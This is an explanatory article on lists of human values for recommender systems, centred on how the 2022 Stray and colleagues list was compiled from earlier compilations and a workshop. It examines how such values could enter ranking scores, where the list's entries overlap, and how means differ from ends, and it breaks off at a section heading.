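# Taxonomies of human values for recommender systems: how they were compiled, what can be measured and what is missing

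## What recommender systems optimize and what counts as a value

A recommender system is software that selects and orders content for each person, usually without a search query. Recommender systems choose the posts in a social media feed, the next video on YouTube, the songs in a streaming playlist and the stories in a news app, and some choose which job openings a person sees. Since about 2020, researchers and practitioners have listed human values that this software should serve, including well-being, autonomy, fairness and safety. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) contains one such list. Twenty-one people from universities, non-profit organisations and companies such as Meta, Google and Spotify wrote the paper, and a journal version followed in June 2024.

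Early recommenders asked people what they liked. GroupLens, built in the mid-1990s for the internet discussion forum Usenet, let readers rate a post with one keystroke and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. Netflix used star ratings. But *Beyond Engagement*, from Partnership on AI (a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and media organisations), recounts that most people do not bother to rate things. Designers turned to behaviour instead, using clicks and purchases at first and later comments and watch time. Much of the argument about values stems from this change, because clicks are far harder to interpret than opinions, though they are also far easier to collect.

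### From a pool of items to a feed

Most large systems share a design, which Stray and colleagues describe in simplified form. First comes moderation, in which people and classifiers remove items that break the platform's rules. The remaining pool may hold billions of items, too many to examine closely each time someone opens an app, so candidate generation uses fast, crude searches to cut it to a few hundred or a few thousand. Ranking then scores each candidate. Many systems finish by re-ranking, which compares the best-scoring items with one another and adjusts their order. The set of items the user sees at one time is called the slate.

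X, formerly Twitter, has published much of its code, so outsiders can follow these stages in a real product. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) traces a post through the version released in September 2025. The system gathers about 1,700 posts from accounts the user follows and from about 35 other sources. It drops posts that are more than 48 hours old or that the user has already seen, and a model predicts 15 kinds of reaction to each of the rest. The order is less tidy than in the sketch because X filters both before and after ranking. The later filtering can remove posts that another model has labelled as spam, gore or adult content.

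Re-ranking exists because rankers usually score one item at a time. In the Partnership's example, a news ranker that scores each story separately might fill all ten top slots with stories about Donald Trump, even though each story may deserve its score. X (2026) explains in the notes to its rewritten code that it deliberately keeps each post's score independent of the other candidates so that it can store and reuse scores. A separate step then adds variety by lowering the scores of posts by an author who already appears.

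### The ranking score

Ranking is where personalization happens, and the arithmetic is simple. In its typical form the score is

$$S = \sum_k w_k\,p_k + \sum_j v_j\,q_j$$

Here $S$ is the score of one item for one user at one moment. For each kind of response $k$, such as a like, a reply or a long look, $p_k$ is the predicted probability that the user will respond to the item in that way, and the weight $w_k$ sets how much that response counts. The second sum covers all other signals about the item, such as the credibility of its source, where $q_j$ is a signal and $v_j$ is its weight.

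According to Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, X's weights in 2023 included 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking post A, a 4% chance of reposting it and a 1% chance of replying, while for post B the chances are 4%, 1% and 2% (these probabilities are invented). Adding up the weighted probabilities gives A a score of 0.10 + 0.04 + 0.135 = 0.275 and B a score of 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.27 = 0.30. B ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like A. In August 2026 X published new weights, with 5 for a reply. If only the reply weight changes, from 13.5 to 5, A ranks first by 0.19 to 0.13, even though the predictions about the user are the same.

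The example is constructed so that the order of posts reverses, but when Li and Gao ran X's new weights through their simulation of the feed, the order barely changed. The example still illustrates their distinction between the two factors in each product. The probability is a forecast, which data can prove right or wrong, and the weight is "a judgment made by the platform". Platforms do not always reveal that judgment. Bekavac and Mayer found that all 30 weights in the 2025 release were set to a default of zero and the values in actual use were missing. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to disclose the main parameters of their recommenders in plain language, but it does not mention source code.

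A listed value such as autonomy can influence a slate of recommendations only if it is implemented as a term in the score, a weight on a term, a constraint on the result or a filter on the candidate pool.

Adding new terms to the score is the most flexible of these options. In Hendrix's interview *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (2024), Jonathan Stray, the lead author of the 2022 list, described how platforms survey a small number of users about particular items, train a model on the replies, and predict how every other user would have answered. They include this prediction in the score alongside predicted clicks. Changing the weights can have a similar effect without new data. X puts negative weights on the predicted chance that a user will block, mute or report an author, and Facebook removed some of the engagement terms for posts it classified as political.

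Constraints can apply to the slate, as when a platform caps the number of items from one source, or to the engineers who change the product. Stray and colleagues describe numeric "guardrails" that limit how much a later product change may reduce a metric such as diversity. Filters are the coarsest tool because they can only include or exclude an item.

A company can also serve a value by changing the product around the recommender, without changing how the recommender selects items. For example, it can place articles from other viewpoints beneath each story or offer limits on screen time.

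Generative recommenders, a newer type of system, produce item identifiers directly from a user's history, much as a language model produces words. According to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026), most serve as the candidate-generation stage of the old pipeline, but some, beginning with OneRec, replace the whole pipeline. Developers then tune the model against a reward. *Gryphon-v2* (2026) lists the kinds of reward in use, including learned models of preference and direct feedback from users. If a system has no separate ranking score to edit, developers have to introduce a value through the reward or a filter. Their measures of success have changed less than the systems have. For example, *TGR* (2026) reports increases of 0.60% in click-through rate and 1.70% in total reading time for a generative system at the Chinese company Tencent.

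### Engagement, and where it goes wrong

Clicks, likes and reading time are all forms of engagement. People in the industry use the word loosely, so Stray and colleagues define it as a set of behaviours that users produce in the ordinary course of using a platform and that are "thought to correlate with value to the user, the platform, or other stakeholders". The words "thought to" matter because the link between a behaviour and value is a guess, and it may be a poor one.

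Clickbait is the standard example of the gap between what people click and what they value. Partnership on AI writes that it "lives entirely in the difference between user value and user clicks". Early news recommenders treated a click on a headline as evidence that the story was valuable to the reader. A headline that promises a revelation gets clicks even if the story contains none. The system counts each click as a success and shows the headline to more people, because the click data doesn't record readers' annoyance.

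The gap extends beyond headlines. Li and Gao cite a 2025 audit by Milli and colleagues, which found that X's timeline amplifies divisive content that users say they do not want. A society may also have reasons to object to such content regardless of how the individual user feels, and a score made of one person's predicted reactions doesn't account for those reasons unless someone adds a term for them.

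Ranking by engagement has some value. In Hendrix's interview, Stray pointed out that it keeps people coming back, and that someone who returns for months or years is probably getting something out of it. Stray also said that no platform has ranked by engagement alone since around 2014 or 2015. Ravi Iyer, who worked at Meta for four and a half years, agreed that companies add signals of quality but said that engagement terms still dominate. The quality signals do seem to matter. When Facebook tested a feed in 2019 without its quality terms, such as predictions of clickbait and authoritativeness, people used the platform less. According to Iyer, the benefit of such terms takes about two years to appear, which is a long time for a product team to wait.

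### Value, stakeholder, operationalization

If engagement is only a sign of value, it helps to be clear about what it is meant to be a sign of. Stray and colleagues take their definition from value-sensitive design, a design method that identifies the people a technology affects and builds their values into it. Values are "what a person or group of people consider important in life". The definition is broad, and it is descriptive: it covers what people do care about and leaves open what they ought to care about. (Confusingly, the same authors also write of "value to the user" in the singular, where they mean plain benefit.)

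The values that count are those of the stakeholders, meaning everyone the design affects. For a recommender, that includes users, the creators whose work it promotes or demotes, the company that runs it, and people who are affected without ever using it. For example, residents of a quiet street are stakeholders in a navigation service that starts sending traffic past their homes.

Operationalizing a value means specifying it precisely enough to measure it or build it into a system. "Timeliness" is easy to operationalize because a designer can count posts from the last day as timely and rank older ones lower. Well-being is much harder. Partnership on AI's *Aligning AI to Human Values means Picking the Right Metrics* reconstructs how Facebook attempted it. Research suggested that people feel better when they interact with friends online than when they scroll passively, so in 2017 and 2018 Facebook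 adopted "meaningful social interactions" as its stand-in for well-being. It asked a panel of thousands of users which content they had found most meaningful, trained a model to predict such interactions, and added the predictions to its News Feed ranking.

The company estimated that a related change to its video product cut time on Facebook by about 5%, or 50 million hours a day, so the objective had actually shifted. Facebook published no evaluation, so it is unknown whether anyone's well-being improved. No one had consulted users on the choice of metric, although they had supplied the training data.

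### Why people wanted a list

Facebook's change was typical of the period. Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, collected cases from large commercial recommenders and found the same routine in most of them. A company notices a bad outcome and names it, such as clickbait. It has people label examples and trains a classifier on them. It then uses the classifier to change what the ranking model learns, to choose product changes that improve the resulting metric, or to move individual items up and down. Companies had done this for toxic comments and misinformation, and also for positive goals such as "healthy conversation" on Twitter.

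The routine works, within limits. Flipboard and Facebook both trained clickbait classifiers on human labels. According to the paper, recommenders with such classifiers are more effective than those that rely only on hand-made measures such as the time a reader spends on a page. But companies took up problems one at a time, often after they had become widespread, and each round of research, labelling and training took months if not years. Fixing one problem could also cause another. A platform that switches from maximizing clicks to maximizing time in the app, for example, may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. And because designers had to notice a problem before any work began, the process favoured problems that troubled them and their friends, while users and other stakeholders were seldom involved.

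A list of values is one answer to this. It suggests values to consider before anything has gone wrong, including some that a team of engineers might never have raised. The 2021 paper looked instead for ways to learn values directly from stakeholders, and expressly declined to catalogue ethical issues. Stray and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who both worked on that paper, later helped write the 2022 list. By then, specialists in fairness, well-being, human rights, content integrity and AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what people intend) were also discussing overlapping concerns in different terms. Stray and colleagues treated all these fields as concerned with values, without trying to reconcile them, and set out to compile a shared list from earlier catalogues and expert discussion.

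The 2022 preprint lists values, and people asked why it did not list harms, which can look more urgent, since a feed that contributes to depression seems more pressing than one that could make its users a bit happier. The preprint concedes that the difference is sometimes only in the wording, because a harm is often a value that the system has failed to respect. It also cites biomedical ethics, where a long-established set of principles includes a duty to do good alongside the duty to avoid harm. The more interesting argument is that a recommender with instructions only about what to avoid has no basis for ranking what remains. A rule against false news removes the false stories but leaves thousands of true ones, and the system still has to put ten of them at the top.

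For years, many platforms have used engagement as the positive part of the score and subtracted points for harm. Such a system works, but if every value enters the formula as a penalty or a filter, then by default, predicted clicks and replies decide the order of everything that remains, which is nearly the whole feed. Some positive goal is always in the score, whether or not anybody chose it with values in mind, though this does not show that any particular list of values is the right one.

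## How the 2022 list was compiled

To compile the 2022 list, Stray and colleagues first searched for existing compilations of values, issues and risks, whether for recommenders or for AI in general. They used four: a survey of AI ethics documents, a BBC research project on what matters to young people, and two standards from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE). They combined these into a first draft and discussed it at a workshop with about 40 people. They then added material from the workshop, and merged and edited the entries into the 31 in the appendix. They do not report where they searched or which compilations they left out.

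### The four compilations

Jessica Fjeld recalled in an interview with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2020) that in early 2018 a new set of AI principles seemed to come out every other day. The same vocabulary kept recurring, and Fjeld wanted a way to measure how similar the documents really were. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (Fjeld, Achten and colleagues, 2020) compared 36 prominent documents and identified 47 principles, which it grouped into themes.

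Principles of this sort mostly set out how those who build or run a system should behave. Accountability, for instance, covers impact assessments, audits and the ability to verify and replicate results. Stray and colleagues cite the survey in their entries on accountability, privacy, safety, inclusiveness and liberty. The material is skewed because organisations publish the principles they are happy to endorse in public. These tend to concern proper conduct and rarely include values such as entertainment.

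The BBC's research supplied more of the values that concern what individuals want for themselves. The 2022 paper cites a 2020 white paper by Lianne Kerlin, a BBC scientist who also co-wrote the 2022 paper. Kerlin (2021) describes the same research in a booklet for the BBC's design teams. The researchers began with more than 100 hours of desk research, covering over 100 academic papers and more than 50 sources of BBC data. They also held 20 in-depth interviews and five focus groups, ran seven workshops with a deck of value cards, and collected more than 500 survey responses. They used thematic analysis, which groups what people have said under recurring themes, to arrive at 14 values, such as "belonging to a group", "having autonomy" and "receiving recognition". Partners at Salford University helped review the literature and validate the values, and the researchers tested the wording in focus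 groups.

All the participants were aged 16 to 34, though the BBC's *Human Values Research* (2021), a short web summary, describes them only as "a range of people". The age limit could matter because, as Kerlin notes, older adults generally care more about stability, while the young put pleasure, exploration and stimulation first. Kerlin drew the 14 values partly from what participants said and partly from established psychological models, including Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values.

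Stray and colleagues cite this research in seven of their 31 entries, more often than they cite any other compilation. In the journal version, they also call it "a large user survey" when they explain how their approach relates to user research. That description overstates the role of the surveys, which Kerlin used to learn which values people put first at different stages of life. The values seem to have come largely from the interviews, the focus groups and the literature.

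The IEEE's two standards have less to do with what people want. IEEE 7010, from 2020, covers how to assess the effects of AI on human well-being. Schiff and Ayesh (2020), in *IEEE 7010*, introduce it as one of the first international standards on the social and ethical implications of AI, with guidance for people who design, deploy or buy such systems. The 2022 list draws on it as a compilation of metrics, and someone has to decide what a metric measures before it yields a value. For example, one indicator of safety in the 2022 paper's appendix is the feeling that most people can be trusted, which could as easily indicate community or tolerance.

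The entries in the appendix cite psychological scales and national surveys directly. None cites IEEE 7010, so readers cannot tell which of those scales and surveys, if any, were taken from that standard.

IEEE 7000, from 2021, is a standard process for addressing ethical concerns while designing a system. It contributed definitions to the 2022 list, and Stray and colleagues cite it for control, privacy, transparency and environmental sustainability. The sustainability definition consists of 16 terms. It starts with respect for the environment and natural habitat, but most of the terms, such as maintainability, redundancy, reconfigurability and "forgiveness", are about making a machine last.

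The length of the first draft is unknown. The 47 principles and the BBC's 14 values alone would make 61 items, many of them overlapping. Citations are only a rough guide to where an entry came from, because they record where the authors found a definition they liked. Sixteen of the 31 entries cite none of the four compilations. These include fairness, which was almost certainly in the draft already, and diversity, for which the authors quote earlier work by Natali Helberger, a co-author.

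### The workshop

None of the four compilations dealt specifically with recommenders. Stray and colleagues also wanted to know who each value mattered to, so they sought the views of different stakeholders through Partnership on AI, where two of the co-authors worked. The Partnership had already run a workshop on what recommenders should aim for, whose participants had contributed to a bibliography of research on the subject. Stray and colleagues asked their own participants for references too.

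The authors sent a broad invitation to people who worked for the Partnership's roughly 100 member organisations, and about 40 responded. In small groups, these participants discussed the draft list and how its values would apply to recommenders. In a survey before the workshop, 14 identified themselves as being from civil society (non-profits and advocacy groups, for example), 8 from industry and 7 from academia. The sectors of the other 11 or so are unknown. Almost all participants were based in the US. The authors write that they expected this and included ideas from other ethical traditions to compensate.

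Industry did not dominate the workshop, at least by headcount, but the participants were people who deal with technology professionally. The paper describes its approach as multi-stakeholder, yet an invitation to the Partnership's member organisations would not normally reach a teenager with a video feed or a musician whose income depends on a streaming service. The workshop brought in experts who could speak about such people, and elsewhere the journal version describes the participants as experts from academia, civil society and industry.

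The material for the list, gathered after the workshop, consisted of all the values that came up in the transcripts, those in the literature that participants had submitted, and anything participants mentioned in a brief follow-up survey. The transcripts could include a value that someone raised only once in passing, whereas values that had already been written about were more likely to appear in the submitted literature. Through the survey, participants could add values they had thought of afterwards or had not had a chance to raise.

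As the authors describe it, every value mentioned at this stage went into the long list, whether one person mentioned it or thirty did. Almost all the selection therefore happened later, when the authors edited the list themselves.

### Two accounts of the procedure

That description of the workshop comes from the journal version of June 2024. Stray and colleagues describe the process differently in the preprint of July 2022. They write that the Partnership surveyed about 40 of its members before the workshop. Each member chose a type of recommender, such as social media or a news aggregator, and rated how important each value was for it. After the workshop, the authors used the feedback to refine the list and its definitions. They mention transcripts, submitted references and a second survey only in the journal version, where they do not mention the ratings.

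The accounts are compatible, since one questionnaire could have asked for both a person's sector and a set of ratings. But in the preprint the participants judge a list that the authors have already drawn up, while in the journal version they mainly supply more material for it. Extra material makes a list broader, whereas ratings could have shown which values the participants thought mattered most, and whether this differed between a news app and a social network. Neither version of the list includes the ratings, and in both the authors say they do not try to rank the values.

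The preprint also describes a step that the journal version omits. The authors added "a few more items by hand", using their judgement as practitioners and researchers, so that the list would cover known problems with recommenders. Their example is polarization. Because it is a harm, they listed it under the opposing value, "tolerance, constructive discourse". That entry in the appendix describes the damage polarization does to democracy and gives measures of polarization as the indicator. Someone who read only the journal version would naturally assume that this concern came from a compilation or from the workshop.

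Adding items by hand is reasonable, because twenty-one people with experience of recommenders are likely to know of problems that a survey of general AI principles would miss. But it helps readers to know which items were added this way, and the paper identifies only one, polarization.

The journal version describes a fuller procedure than the preprint, but its appendix has the same 31 entries. The one new value, "entertainment", appears in a summary table but has no entry in the appendix, and so no definition, indicator or example design there. If the authors collected values more broadly after the preprint, that added only "entertainment". But an account of the workshop came out in 2021, before the preprint, so the most likely explanation is that they did most of the work once and described it in more detail for the journal.

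### Inspiration and recognition, from the BBC to the list

The effects of editing are easiest to see in entries with a clear origin. The entries "inspiration, awe" and "recognition, acknowledgment" both quote Kerlin's white paper, and the BBC booklet has a chapter on each of the original values.

In the booklet, "being inspired" is mainly about other people. Kerlin explains that people copy others they see rewarded, learn from others' mistakes and look for role models, often ones who resemble them, because success then seems within reach. Young people told the researchers that they admired other people's lifestyles on social media. They also spoke of a "warped view of reality", and Kerlin warns that heavily filtered images pressure people to look a certain way. The chapter includes questions for designers about how to provide authentic sources of inspiration, a diverse range of stories and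 some verification of information.

Stray and colleagues kept the idea that people look to others for guidance in uncertain times. They added "awe" to the name without explaining why, and they turned the value into an instruction that platforms should show users content that will inspire, motivate or guide them. Their indicator is a psychological scale that measures how inspired people feel and whether they want to act on that feeling. Their example design ranks posts higher when a classifier identifies them as inspiring. They cite one such classifier by a group that included Alon Halevy, the second author of the 2022 paper.

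In the 2022 list, the role model has become a type of content. That change is sensible for a system that ranks items, but the concern about authenticity was lost, so a filtered photograph of someone's perfect holiday might well count as inspiring.

"Receiving recognition" kept more of its wording. In the booklet, Kerlin argues that people need approval from others as well as self-acceptance, a point the 2022 paper quotes. But Kerlin also criticizes social media for turning approval into a number through likes, follows and comments, which leaves people who depend on that number vulnerable when it is low. Kerlin asks designers to celebrate effort over popularity, and to boost self-esteem without creating dependency. One interviewee praised a community that made a point of showing off its members' achievements without using popularity metrics.

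Under the 2022 list's entry on recognition, platforms should provide ways for other people to recognize a user's contributions or worth. The example design is a "Celebrate" reaction button like LinkedIn's. Congratulating a person on a new job is closer to what Kerlin had in mind than liking a photograph, but reactions of either kind are easy to count and compare, which was the problem. The button is only an illustration, and Kerlin, as one of the list's authors, may have been content with it. However, the list doesn't include the warning about counting and comparing, so a designer who works from the list alone won't see it.

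Other BBC values are harder to trace in the 2022 list. "Having stability", "having impact" and "understanding myself" have no entry with a similar name. "Exploring the world" may be part of "knowledge, informativeness", where the authors quote Kerlin on curiosity. They might have dropped stability or thought that safety covered it.

### Merging without a rule

Stray and colleagues write that they merged and edited entries "through several rounds of reviews", but they publish no rule for deciding when two values are the same. They say they aimed for definitions more specific than "do good" and less specific than a particular metric, and they call this the main challenge of the exercise. This aim does not settle many individual cases.

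The finished list doesn't consistently follow any one rule for combining values. Values that rely on the same evidence are sometimes listed separately. Liberty and freedom of expression have their own entries, although the indicator for liberty simply refers readers to the mechanisms for freedom of expression. A broad value can also appear alongside the narrower ones it contains, as well-being does, although its entry describes it as encompassing many of the other values. Yet agency, autonomy and efficacy share an entry, even though the paper cites one psychological scale for self-efficacy and another for autonomy.

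These choices are defensible, but they do not follow from a common principle, so another team with the same transcripts and references might have finished with 20 entries or 45. This hardly matters to a designer looking for ideas, but it matters more to anyone who counts entries, for example to check how much of the list a platform covers. Such a count would give a lot of weight to psychological needs, partly because the BBC had divided them so finely.

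Editing was also the main step at which values could be dropped, and the authors published no record of what they cut. Eight of the journal version's 22 authors worked at Meta, Google, Spotify or Adobe. There is no sign that they kept values awkward for their employers off the published list, which includes privacy, accountability and labor, but nobody outside the group can check this without the long list.

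### The authors' case for the method

Stray and colleagues wanted a reasonably broad set of values that would give people in industry, academia and policy a shared language, so that discussions already under way could make progress. They were not trying to find values that apply everywhere, and they think a complete list is probably impossible. In the preprint, they add that a comprehensive review of the field would be massive and that the field is changing quickly. They describe the appendix as "one list of broadly important themes".

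This is a good answer to the complaint that some value is missing, because a vocabulary can be useful even if it has gaps. Combining documents, user research and expert discussion also makes sense, because a list drawn from different kinds of source can include values that one kind would miss. For example, people talking about their own lives are unlikely to bring up audit requirements, and awe is unlikely to come up in writing about audits.

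Stray and colleagues present the method as a complement to user research. They note that the list includes the values found in qualitative studies of recommender users, and that it overlaps with the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals on subjects such as health, education, inequality and climate. The overlap with the UN's goals is weak evidence that the list is complete, because any list this broad would share some subjects with them. Comparison with the user studies is a better test, because it could have revealed a serious omission.

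The journal version does not always keep to these modest claims. Its first research question is which human values are "most relevant" to the design and operation of recommenders, and it says this was answered by reviewing compilations and gathering structured feedback from experts. A review and a workshop can show that a value is relevant to somebody, but showing that these 31 are more relevant than others would have required a comparison. The preprint describes one, in which the Partnership's members rated each value for a particular type of recommender, but the journal version neither includes nor mentions the ratings.

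## What the 2022 list contains

The journal version of the 2022 list has 32 values under six themes. Stray and colleagues took the themes from the subjects people tend to discuss when they talk about recommenders, rather than from a theory of value. The table lists the values in each theme alphabetically.

| Theme | Values |
|---|---|
| Usefulness (3) | Agency, autonomy, efficacy; control; usefulness |
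| Well-being (11) | Care, compassion, empathy; community, belonging; connection; entertainment; inspiration, awe; mental health; physical health; recognition, acknowledgment; self-actualization, personal growth; self-expression, authenticity; well-being |
| Legal and human rights (7) | Accessibility, inclusiveness; accountability; fairness, equality, equity; freedom of expression; liberty; privacy; transparency and explainability |
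| Public discourse (5) | Accuracy (factuality); civic engagement; diversity; knowledge, informativeness; tolerance, constructive discourse |
| Safety (1) | Safety, security |
| Societal values (5) | Duty; environmental sustainability; labor; progress; tradition, history |

Entertainment is the only value without a row in the appendix. The paper covers it mostly in one sentence of the discussion of well-being, as something that can contribute to well-being, especially in the short term. That is very little coverage for the value that probably brings most people to a video or music service.

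The division into themes is not fully settled. In the preprint, which has five themes, Stray and colleagues mention progress, work, sustainability, tradition and civic engagement in one paragraph at the end of their discussion of public discourse. In the journal version, they gave societal values a separate theme but left civic engagement under public discourse. But their evidence on civic engagement, an experiment in which social media messages raised voter turnout by about 1%, appears in the section on well-being.

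Both versions acknowledge that the societal values did not come up as particularly relevant to online platforms, either in the literature or among the people consulted. These values stayed on the list because some recommenders might still have reason to promote them. An online shop, for instance, could direct customers towards goods that do less climate damage.

### How an entry is laid out

Each row of the appendix has three parts. The interpretation explains what the value could mean for a recommender, mostly through quotations from standards, treaties and earlier research. The example indicator could show whether a system supports the value, and the example design is a feature or policy that might promote it. Here are three rows, slightly condensed.

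| Value | Interpretation | Example indicator | Example design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Users can revise their preferences, customize recommendations and request new ones. They can determine settings, events and experiences. The platform lets them control what it selects for them and how it shares what they create. | Agreement with "I feel in control of my news feed"; a locus of control scale, with items such as "Other people usually control my life" | Recommender controls |
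| Accuracy (factuality) | An AI system makes correct judgements, predictions and recommendations. It makes accurate information readily available and does not spread untrustworthy information. | Credibility metrics, such as the prevalence of misinformation among recommended items and users' engagement with it | Misinformation classifiers; prompts to consider accuracy before sharing |
| Progress | People have the right to pursue their economic, social and cultural development freely, as United Nations documents set out. | The UN Human Development Index | None that the authors know of |

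The row for accuracy covers the correctness of a system's predictions in its first sentence and the truth of content in its second. A recommender that correctly predicts which conspiracy video a user will watch is accurate in the first sense but fails badly in the second. The second is probably the intended meaning, since the indicator, both designs and the word "factuality" in the name all concern the truth of the content. The first comes from a quotation about AI systems in general.

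Safety has the same problem. One quotation is about an AI system that does what it is supposed to do without harming living beings, and another is about a digital environment that does not leave people feeling stressed or harassed. The entry could therefore cover both an engineer's work testing software for reliability and a moderator's work removing hate speech.

The row for progress gives a designer almost nothing to work with, because the Human Development Index measures whole countries and the last column is empty. Most rows are more practical, but none is a specification, because Stray and colleagues present the interpretations as possible ones and the indicators as measures that someone "might" use.

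### Values that are easy to confuse

**Usefulness and utility.** A useful recommender often shows people things they would not have known to search for. The authors give the example of news, since people can't search for an event they haven't heard of. They avoid the word "utility" because economists use it in a technical sense, roughly a number that ranks outcomes by how much someone prefers them. They also discuss usefulness to creators and the platform. A news publisher, for example, may not expect its recommender to earn money but still needs to benefit from it in some way. The appendix row mentions only users, though one of its indicators, long-term retention, also matters to platforms.

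**Control and agency.** The list distinguishes control over the recommender from agency, which is power over the rest of one's life. Playlists and a choice of news topics give a user control. A recommender that helps someone find a course or a job supports that person's agency, even if it has no settings. The agency entry also includes a rule that platforms should not manipulate users for the benefit of other stakeholders.

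The appendix blurs this distinction. It gives "Recommender controls" as the only example design for both entries, with the same three references, and it lists the statement "Other people usually control my life" under control, although the statement is about agency. The paper distinguishes more carefully between feeling in control and having control. It points out that placebo settings can make users more satisfied without improving anything, and that users may not notice settings that have large effects.

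**Accuracy and informativeness.** Accuracy concerns whether information is true, while informativeness concerns whether the right information reaches the right people at the right time. A feed of correct football scores is accurate but not informative for someone whose street is about to flood. The authors suggest that a recommender could show a news story if the user has expressed interest in the topic, is affected by the events, or has an opportunity to help. They add that nobody has yet translated such ideas effectively into algorithms.

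**Connection and community.** Connection is closeness to other individuals, such as friends with whom one can share "joys and sorrows". Community is the feeling that members of a group matter to one another and to the group. A person can have either without the other, for example by belonging happily to a choir without confiding in anyone there. The indicators overlap here too, because one of the scales under connection includes an item on whether people online "make me feel like I belong".

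Privacy has three senses in the list. The first concerns what the system itself knows or infers about a user, such as an illness. The second concerns whether it reveals such information directly to other users or to outside companies. The third concerns leaks through the recommendations themselves. If a service recommends an obscure film because someone with similar tastes watched it, a user who knows who shares their tastes may be able to guess who watched it. Researchers in differential privacy, a field that develops mathematical limits on what outputs reveal about individuals, study this kind of leak. The example designs in the appendix are federated recommendation, which trains a model without collecting everyone's raw data in one place, and controls that limit data use. Neither mainly addresses leaks through the recommendations.

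Stray and colleagues discuss polarization under tolerance and radicalization under safety. Polarization is a hardening of political divisions across a whole population. They use "radicalization" to refer to a small number of individuals who break with mainstream norms and may turn to violence. A country could become more polarized without any rise in extremist violence, so evidence about one is not enough to draw conclusions about the other.

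### Means and ends

Some of these values matter for their own sake, others mainly for what they help bring about. Canca (2020), in *Operationalizing AI Ethics Principles*, found that many published sets of AI principles mix the two kinds without considering how they relate. Canca takes three core principles from applied ethics: respect for autonomy, beneficence (avoiding harm and doing good) and justice. Canca argues that most other principles serve to protect these three. Transparency, for example, is valued because it allows people to understand, engage with and audit systems that affect them, rather than for its own sake.

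In practice, instruments can replace one another. In Canca's example, an AI system that helps judges set bail has to be explainable, because judges and defendants need to engage with its reasoning and check it for bias. A system that optimizes a car's energy use does not need to be explainable, because drivers need information about outcomes and safety, and rigorous testing protects them better than an account of how the software works. By the same reasoning, a music service could leave out the explanation beside each song if good controls protected listeners' autonomy just as well. Explanations would be harder to give up in a service that recommends job openings, because they make discrimination easier to detect. Core principles cannot replace one another, and Canca would call in an ethics expert when they conflict.

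Stray and colleagues cite Canca and apply the distinction between means and ends to their own list. They write that privacy, agency, control, transparency, accessibility and accountability seem to derive much of their importance from the principles they serve. All six fall under two themes, "usefulness" and "legal and human rights". But neither the summary table nor the appendix separates means from ends, although the row for transparency quotes Canca's description of it as instrumental. The table therefore lists accountability and mental health as if they were values of the same kind.

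The distinction between means and ends is also hard to apply to the entries as written. The paper counts agency as a means, but puts it in the same entry as autonomy, which Canca considers an end. Some values that the paper does not identify as means also look like means. It presents accuracy as important because it contributes to people's decisions, and quotes a definition of diversity in which varied sources help citizens reach balanced decisions.

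Privacy is the most debatable case, because many people object to being watched even if nobody misuses the information. For them, privacy is not just a way of protecting something else. The heading "legal and human rights" fits their view better than the label "instrumental", because a right usually holds even on occasions when it produces no benefit. A designer who disagrees with Canca about privacy will also disagree about what can replace it.

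### A taxonomy or a checklist

"List", its authors' own word, describes the 2022 list better than "taxonomy", which later researchers have used. A taxonomy in the strict sense sorts things into classes that do not overlap and that together cover the whole subject. The list's entries overlap a good deal, and its authors never aimed for complete coverage.

Well-being, which is both a theme and an entry, is the clearest case. The authors explain that policy-makers use the term as an umbrella for many values, while the entry refers to a person's subjective experience. But one of the scales in the appendix's well-being row is broader than that, covering autonomy, purpose in life and positive relationships, all of which have close counterparts elsewhere on the list. Well-being also appears in other rows. The mental health row quotes a definition that begins "a state of well-being", and the indicator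 for physical health is the World Health Organization's well-being index. Screen-time limits are an example design for both well-being and mental health.

The list includes charitable donations as an indicator of civic engagement, and features for making them as an example design for both community and duty.

The level of detail varies as well. Well-being has eleven entries, with separate ones for connection and community, while safety has one, which has to cover bullying, disturbing content and incitement to violence. Fourteen of the 32 entries join two or three terms, and the terms are not always synonyms. For example, one entry includes both explainability, which can mean telling a user why a post appeared, and transparency, which can mean publishing figures for researchers or auditors about what the whole platform shows. A company could easily do one without the other, and it would then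 be unclear whether it had satisfied the entry.

Overlap can even help a team that uses the list as a checklist. The designs for mental health include an option to report harassment or bullying, and those for safety include hate speech moderation and an option to report harmful content. A reviewer who misses harassment under one entry will probably think of it under the other.

Overlap between entries causes trouble when a platform adds them up in a ranking score. Suppose it gave every value on the list a weight of 1. An appeal for a local food bank might earn points for community, care, duty and civic engagement, while a careful article about interest rates might earn them only for accuracy and knowledge. The engineers would have given generosity twice the weight of good information without deciding to. To avoid this, they would have to merge related entries or choose weights that allow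 for the overlap.

Kolluri, Su and colleagues faced this problem in *Alexandria* (2025), when they built a browser extension that lets people reorder their X feeds by values they choose. They combined the 2022 list, which they counted as 30 values, with five other value systems, including Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs and a taxonomy of what Reddit communities value. This gave them 145 values. They removed those that a single post cannot express, which left 111. A language model then labelled posts from the feeds of 100 users, and the researchers merged any two values whose labels had a correlation of 0.6 or more, reducing the list to 78.

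The values in the 2022 list also apply to different parts of a recommender system. In their first cut, Kolluri and colleagues removed values including control over the recommender, which is a property of the platform, and diversity of content, which takes more than one post. Inspiration, by contrast, can be a property of a single post. A team that wanted to promote all three would have to work on the settings for control, the slate for diversity and the scores of individual items for inspiration.

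The merging is weaker evidence about the 2022 list because it covered six value systems, and most of the overlap may be between the systems rather than within any one of them. Correlation also shows only that two values tend to appear in the same posts. Compassion and physical health, for example, might often appear together in posts about illness and still be different values.

In an experiment with 257 people, those with the whole library could express what they wanted more precisely than those with a single value system. But a value meant something different in the extension than in the 2022 list, because users could move posts down as well as up. The researchers imagine a user who is tired of other people's achievements and lowers the ranking of "Inspiration, Awe". The 2022 entry on inspiration calls for platforms to show users inspiring content and doesn't account for users who may have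 had enough of it.

### Regrouping the list for other stakeholders

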